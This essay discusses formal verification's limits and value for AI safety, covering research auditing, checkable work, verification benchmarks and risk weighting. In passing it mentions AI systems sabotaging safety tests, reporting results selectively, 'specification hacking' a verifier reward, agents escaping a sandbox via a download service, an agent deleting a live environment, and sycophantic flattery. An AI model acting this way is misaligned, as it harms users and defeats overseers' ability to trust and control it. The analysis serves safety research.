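Discarding the AI's commentary takes little value away from a compiler, because people want to run it, but can take away most of the value of mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. Without the explanation, researchers may also find it harder to decide what to study next, and so rely more on the AI for direction.

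Finally, people can audit the AI's choices afterward. In *SciΠvot* (2026), 13 PhD students and postdocs read records of research projects they had never worked on and tried to pick the better of two plans, with the senior researcher's correction determining the right answer. They were right in 182 of 248 cases (73%), compared with about 50% for guessing. So outsiders can often identify the better plan from a record, but these participants had AI assistants to explain it, and an untrusted assistant might bias the audit too.

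The auditors need the full record, including abandoned work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that automated research systems may select which results to report after seeing them. Auditors also need to see many decisions before they can distinguish a pattern from chance. An AI that chose three of ten projects at random each round would have a 17% chance of missing the most important one in five straight rounds, and a 3% chance in ten. By the time anyone knows which projects were important in ten rounds, the audit may be too late to help.

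### Is poor direction less dangerous than sabotage?

There is a good case that an AI does less harm by working on the wrong problems than by sabotaging a safety test. If it sabotages a test, a company may release a dangerous system because it believes the system is safe. If it only works on the wrong problems, the company gets true theorems but no solution. Bowkis and colleagues make a related distinction between failing to find a way to make an AI safe and wrongly believing that one has found it. In the first case, people know they have failed and can wait, change direction or ask someone else.

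This argument assumes that they have time to wait. Suppose a safety programme needs 12 months of well-directed work, and the company will release its next system in 24 months whatever happens. Nine months of misdirected work would still leave 15, which is enough. If the release is 18 months away, the same mistake leaves only nine months for 12 months of work. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that the work may have to be done very fast if AI develops quickly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. If they are right, a year of poorly directed work could use up most of the time available.

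Poor direction can also create the false confidence that makes sabotage so dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that correct pieces of research can add up to a wrong safety assessment if people misjudge how the pieces are related. Suppose each of the three theorems has a 10% chance of being irrelevant to how the new system behaves. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are irrelevant is 1 in 1,000. If all three theorems depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is 1 in 10. An AI that chooses the projects can choose three that share such an assumption.

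So poor direction is the lesser danger as long as the company treats unanswered questions as a reason not to go ahead. If the company instead releases its system because it has three theorems and has found no problems, poor direction leads to a safety failure rather than just wasted time, even though the AI never submitted anything false.

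## How much AI safety work could be made checkable?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI safety work a machine could check. One way to estimate this roughly is to go through a published list of research areas and ask whether anyone could write a formal statement that settles whether work in each area is good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a suitable list. More than 100 people contributed to it, including staff of governments and leading AI companies, and its main report divides the field into 21 areas.

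By a generous count, six of the 21 contain a substantial part that a machine could check, either now or after a lot of work on specifications. These are secure infrastructure for outside evaluators, limits on hazardous capabilities (because they include sandboxing), the design of safer agents, quantitative verification, monitoring and intervention (because they include mechanisms built into chips), and infrastructure for identifying agents.

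In five more areas, a proof would depend on a formal model that experts dispute: robustness to attack, open-weight models, interactions between agents, the inner workings of AI models, and the oversight of very capable systems. In the other ten, which include evaluations, honesty and the effects of AI on society, nobody knows how to state the main question formally. Other people would sort some areas differently, and the areas differ in size, so the count is better evidence that a minority of the work could be made checkable than it is for any exact percentage.

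### Sorting the work

Most areas mix several kinds of work, so it is easier to give reasons for individual tasks:

| Task | Can a machine check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about an idealised debate between AI systems | Now | The definitions and the proof are both mathematics |
| Write code that signs AI-generated content | Now | The program is short and cryptographers have agreed definitions |
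| Write a program that decides whether an agent may open a file | Now | The rules are short and already formal |
| Build an operating system or sandbox that contains an agent | With much specification work | Someone has to describe everything each component can do |
| Design a chip that reports what is running on it | With much specification work | The circuit has a formal description, but the desired behaviour needs one too |
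| Show that small changes to an input can't fool a network | Relative to a disputed model | People disagree about which changes count as small |
| Show that a group of agents will cooperate | Relative to a disputed model | The result depends on how the other agents behave |
| Make a drone safe around people | Relative to a disputed model | The proof needs a model of weather, wear and people |
| Find out whether a model is honest | In no known way | Nobody has a formal test for what a network believes |
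| Find out whether an evaluation measures the right thing | In no known way | The answer depends on how people will use the model later |
| Decide which risks to accept | In no known way | The decision depends on values |

A task's place in the table can depend on the exact question being asked. The theorem about debate, for example, is checkable now, but whether human judges behave like the theorem's ideal judge is not a mathematical question.

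Secure evaluation infrastructure is one of the more promising areas. Ideally, an outside evaluator could test a model without seeing its parameters, and the developer wouldn't learn which tests the evaluator ran. Both requirements limit what information passes between two parties, and cryptographers have plenty of experience proving such limits. People would still have to judge whether the evaluator chose good tests.

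Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, also has a checkable part. If an attack makes an agent write to a forbidden file, a program can confirm it. But the *Consensus* mentions a competition that found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products, and confirming them all would not show how many remain undiscovered. Users mostly want to know about the undiscovered attacks, so red-teaming is among the ten areas whose main question has no formal statement.

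Hatfield-Dodds would probably call even this sorting too optimistic. In the online discussion *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains*, he argues that nobody can prove safety properties, because they are statements about the world and not about mathematical objects. That seems right for honesty and drones, but it is too strong for a property such as "this program never writes outside its own folder". That property is about software and still matters for safety, although the proof assumes that the hardware works.

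In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro answers this sort of objection by saying that people should design systems to be verifiably safe. For example, a company could let its agents download packages only from a fixed list of approved files, instead of through a general download service like the one OpenAI's agents escaped through in July. The specification would then be much shorter, though the agents would be less useful. Redesign can make a sandbox easier to check, but it's hard to see how it would make an evaluation's relevance checkable.

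### What can AI verify now?

The vericoding success rates in Tegmark's 2025 talk come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). These rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. A user with only one model would have done noticeably worse, as the second row of the table below shows.

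Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models on the whole benchmark. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing, a smaller test covering 77 classical algorithms. Each algorithm has the same requirements in all three languages, which makes comparing the languages fairer.

| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
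| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| *AlgoVeri*, frontier models | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

The tasks in the last row are different and probably harder, so the lower numbers there don't mean that models got worse. The three languages rank in the same order in both tests.

Stronger models have since overtaken the ones in both tests, and specialised systems may already do far better. In *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the start-up Harmonic claims that its Aristotle system scores 96.8% on Verina, a code verification benchmark. In September 2025, the nine general models together had solved only 25.4% of Verina's 189 Lean tasks. The 96.8% is Harmonic's own figure, and the test conditions may have differed a lot. Bursuc and colleagues used ordinary models with simple instructions, whereas Harmonic had used half a million processors to run Lean for its work on the mathematical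 olympiad.

The programs in these tests are also small. Most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and models failed more often when their solutions were longer. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) tried Lean tasks that are closer to real software, based on curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library used by the messaging app Signal. Tegmark said in 2025 that his collaborators were working to make Signal the first formally verified messaging app. Tan's method raised the success rate on a small pilot set of vericoding tasks from 46.2% to 69.2%, but he calls his preliminary results on the cryptography library weak.

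Tan also shows how a success rate can be misleading. He trained a model to write verified Dafny programs by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted one, and its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this was "specification hacking", in which the model exploited weak specifications instead of solving the problems they were meant to describe. After Tan removed the weak tasks and let the model retry with feedback, its score rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two experiments differ in several ways, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much of the first was due to hacking.

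These benchmarks probably understate what a well-equipped team can do. The agents that ported the CompCert compiler and wrote proofs about the small operating system xv6 had experts directing them and far more than five attempts. Those projects are more relevant to control than the benchmarks are, because a company with a few critical programs can spend weeks on each.

### The companies trying to verify ordinary software

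Investors are betting that the same methods will work for everyday software. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that Axiom raised $200 million in March at a valuation of $1.6 billion, when it had about 20 employees. Harmonic was valued at $1.45 billion in its last funding round. Logical Intelligence is working on the same problem.

&Truth, in Palo Alto, is a newer competitor. Its co-founder Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, told the New York Times that AI has proved "massive open conjectures" in mathematics and that people can apply the same formal methods to software. Experts can already verify programs by hand, but it takes years. &Truth hopes that AI will do it in hours or days.

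The analogy with mathematics holds for finding proofs. A system that can write 17 million lines of Lean about the zeta function could probably handle the length of a proof about a web browser. The difficulty is again the specification, and Metz adds that even with one, users will do things the program's designers did not anticipate.

Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, makes a similar objection in the Indian Express article, saying, "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct." For instance, a social media service must handle millions of people behaving unpredictably, and no formal statement defines what makes such a service good.

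This objection is weaker for security than for correctness in general. One of Metz's examples of a bug is a program that writes too much into memory and overwrites other data, which attackers can exploit to break in. "The program never writes outside the memory it owns" means much the same thing for a social network as for a bank, so the same specification can be used for both. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70% of their serious security bugs to memory errors. A simple property can therefore cover many serious bugs, even when nobody can specify everything the program should do. Proofs aren't the only remedy, since languages such as Rust already prevent most memory errors.

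### How much cheaper have proofs become?

The usual benchmark for human effort is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof in Isabelle that its C code meets its specification. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. The project took around 20 person-years, with about 11 spent on the proof of seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and libraries.

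The seL4 proof took about 15 person-months for every thousand lines of code. Few companies would pay that much for ordinary software, which helps explain why, as Tan notes, verification is used mainly for kernels, compilers, cryptography and access-control systems. The proof was also unusually long, with about 23 lines of proof per line of code, compared with the 3 to 10 that Tan gives as a common range.

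It is hard to say how much AI has reduced the effort of verifying software. The six-week port of CompCert isn't a fair comparison with seL4, because CompCert's proofs already existed and the agents could follow them. The AI-written verification of xv6, a teaching operating system about the size of seL4, is a closer comparison. It has reached 1.6 million lines, eight times the length of the seL4 proof, though it also covers hardware details.

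A fairer test would be to give agents a new kernel of seL4's size, with no existing proof to copy, and record how many hours people spend on it. People would probably spend most of those hours on the specification. seL4's highest-level specification was about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of its C code.

### How large a neural network can anyone prove things about?

All these proofs are about ordinary programs, in which people can usually say what each part is for. A neural network, by contrast, is one long calculation with numbers set by training. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved properties of small networks from a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. One property limits the network's score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

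Each network had 300 artificial neurons, and each neuron could be on or off. That gives 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, so the solver had to rule out enormous numbers of them at once. For larger networks, verifiers often save time by calculating a range of possible values for each neuron, but these ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons both output the same number x, between 0 and 1, and a third neuron subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that uses only the two ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors can grow with every layer.

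Verifiers have still made progress. The 2022 edition of an annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training), and verifiers proved for some images that limited changes to the pixels could not change the label. That year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues obtained similar guarantees for a combination of two networks with more than 800 million parameters in total. Their statistical method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote on the label, so the guarantee applies to the result of the vote and holds with high probability rather than certainty.

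These are among the largest networks with useful guarantees, but the guarantees are narrow. Each one covers small changes to a particular image and doesn't show that the original label was right. The idea is also hard to apply to language, where a small change such as adding the word "not" to a request should change the answer.

So model size may not be the main obstacle. Even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters couldn't prove that a model never helps anyone build a biological weapon, because no formal statement defines which answers would help. The *Consensus* concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It suggests using formal verification for AI-written code and for the software that surrounds or contains a model, where the statements to be proved are easier to write.

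### How much reviewing would this save?

Let f be the share of reviewers' time that now goes into work a machine could check. Let s be the cost of reviewing a statement, as a fraction of the cost of reviewing the work itself. If the reviewers now spend one unit of time, they will still spend 1 − f on the uncheckable work, plus f·s on reading statements. Their workload therefore shrinks by a factor of

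1 / ((1 − f) + f·s)

If 90% of the work is checkable (f = 0.9) and reading the statements takes 20% as long as a full review (s = 0.2), the remaining work is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 of the original, a reduction by a factor of about 3.6. If f is only 0.3, the remaining work is 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76, and the factor is about 1.3. Even if reading statements took no time, the factor would be only about 1.4, because the uncheckable 70% would still need a full review.

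The sorted list suggests that f is at the low end for AI safety. If the 21 areas took equal reviewing time and half the work in the six promising ones were checkable, f would be 3/21, or about 0.14. With s at 0.2, total reviewing time would fall by a factor of only 1.13. At a company that mostly writes software for well-defined tasks, f could be far higher.

The value of s varies at least as much. It was close to zero for the Riemann Hypothesis. Judging by line counts, it is about 0.56 for seL4, although a line of specification and a line of C don't take equally long to read. With s at 0.56, even an f of 0.9 gives a factor of only 1.7. But s can be much lower for people who need to verify only one or two properties of a program rather than everything it does.

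The formula also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, which is unlikely if AI makes proofs easy to produce. Suppose reviewers spend 100 hours a month, 30 of them on checkable work. With proofs and an s of 0.2, those 30 hours fall to 6. If the AI then delivers ten times as much checkable work, they rise to 60, and the total is 130 hours. By volume, 81% of the work is now checkable, but the uncheckable part still takes 70 hours, and researchers may be no closer to answering the questions in it.

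### Why the share of risk matters more

Reviewers' time is a poor measure of safety, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a company's AI produces 1,000 theorems and three critical programs: a sandbox, a permission system and a tool that checks software updates. Suppose also that 2% of the total expected harm comes from errors in the theorems, 30% from faults in the three programs, and 68% from everything else. Checking every theorem would remove at most 2% of the harm. Proofs that prevented 90% of the harm from the three programs would remove 27%, even if those programs were a tiny fraction of the AI's output.

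People who verify software already think this way. Amazon has verified Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Companies such as Cloudflare and MongoDB also use it. According to Tan, rigorous testing rather than proof connects the formal version in Lean to the Rust program that customers run, so the guarantee is incomplete. But a fault in the permission system could expose every application that relies on it, so even an incomplete guarantee may be worth more than a perfect one for a minor program.

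A correct permission system can still enforce a bad policy. In late 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had access to a live system and chose to "delete and recreate the environment" to fix a routine problem, which caused a 13-hour outage. This could have happened without any fault in the permission software, because somebody had given the agent the access it used. A proof that the software enforced its policy would have helped only if the policy had forbidden the deletion.

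The benefit of a proof also depends on what else a hostile AI could try. Suppose it has a 20% chance of escaping through a flaw in the sandbox and, independently, a 10% chance of persuading an employee to let it out. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. A sandbox proven to have no flaws reduces this to 10%, which removes almost two-thirds of the risk. If the chance of persuading an employee is 50% instead, the same sandbox reduces the total only from 60% to 50%, a sixth of the risk. A company in the second situation would do better to start by making its staff harder to persuade.

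In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he broadly supports using AI to build verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for working on AI safety. This position is reasonable if most of the danger comes from models' goals or how people use them. It is less convincing if a large part comes from AI systems breaking into other people's computers, since verified software would make such break-ins harder whatever the attacker's goals.

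Past incidents offer some evidence about which is closer to the truth. A proof about the download component might have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, if somebody had thought to specify which requests the component could make. A stricter policy, correctly enforced, would have prevented the Kiro outage. But the *Consensus* also describes how OpenAI's tests in April 2025 missed that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Nobody could have written a formal statement that ruled this out. Three hand-picked cases don't settle this, but researchers could sort a large incident database in the same way and weight each case by the harm it caused. This would measure what proofs could do for safety much better than counting research areas does, although it would miss dangers that have not yet led to an incident.
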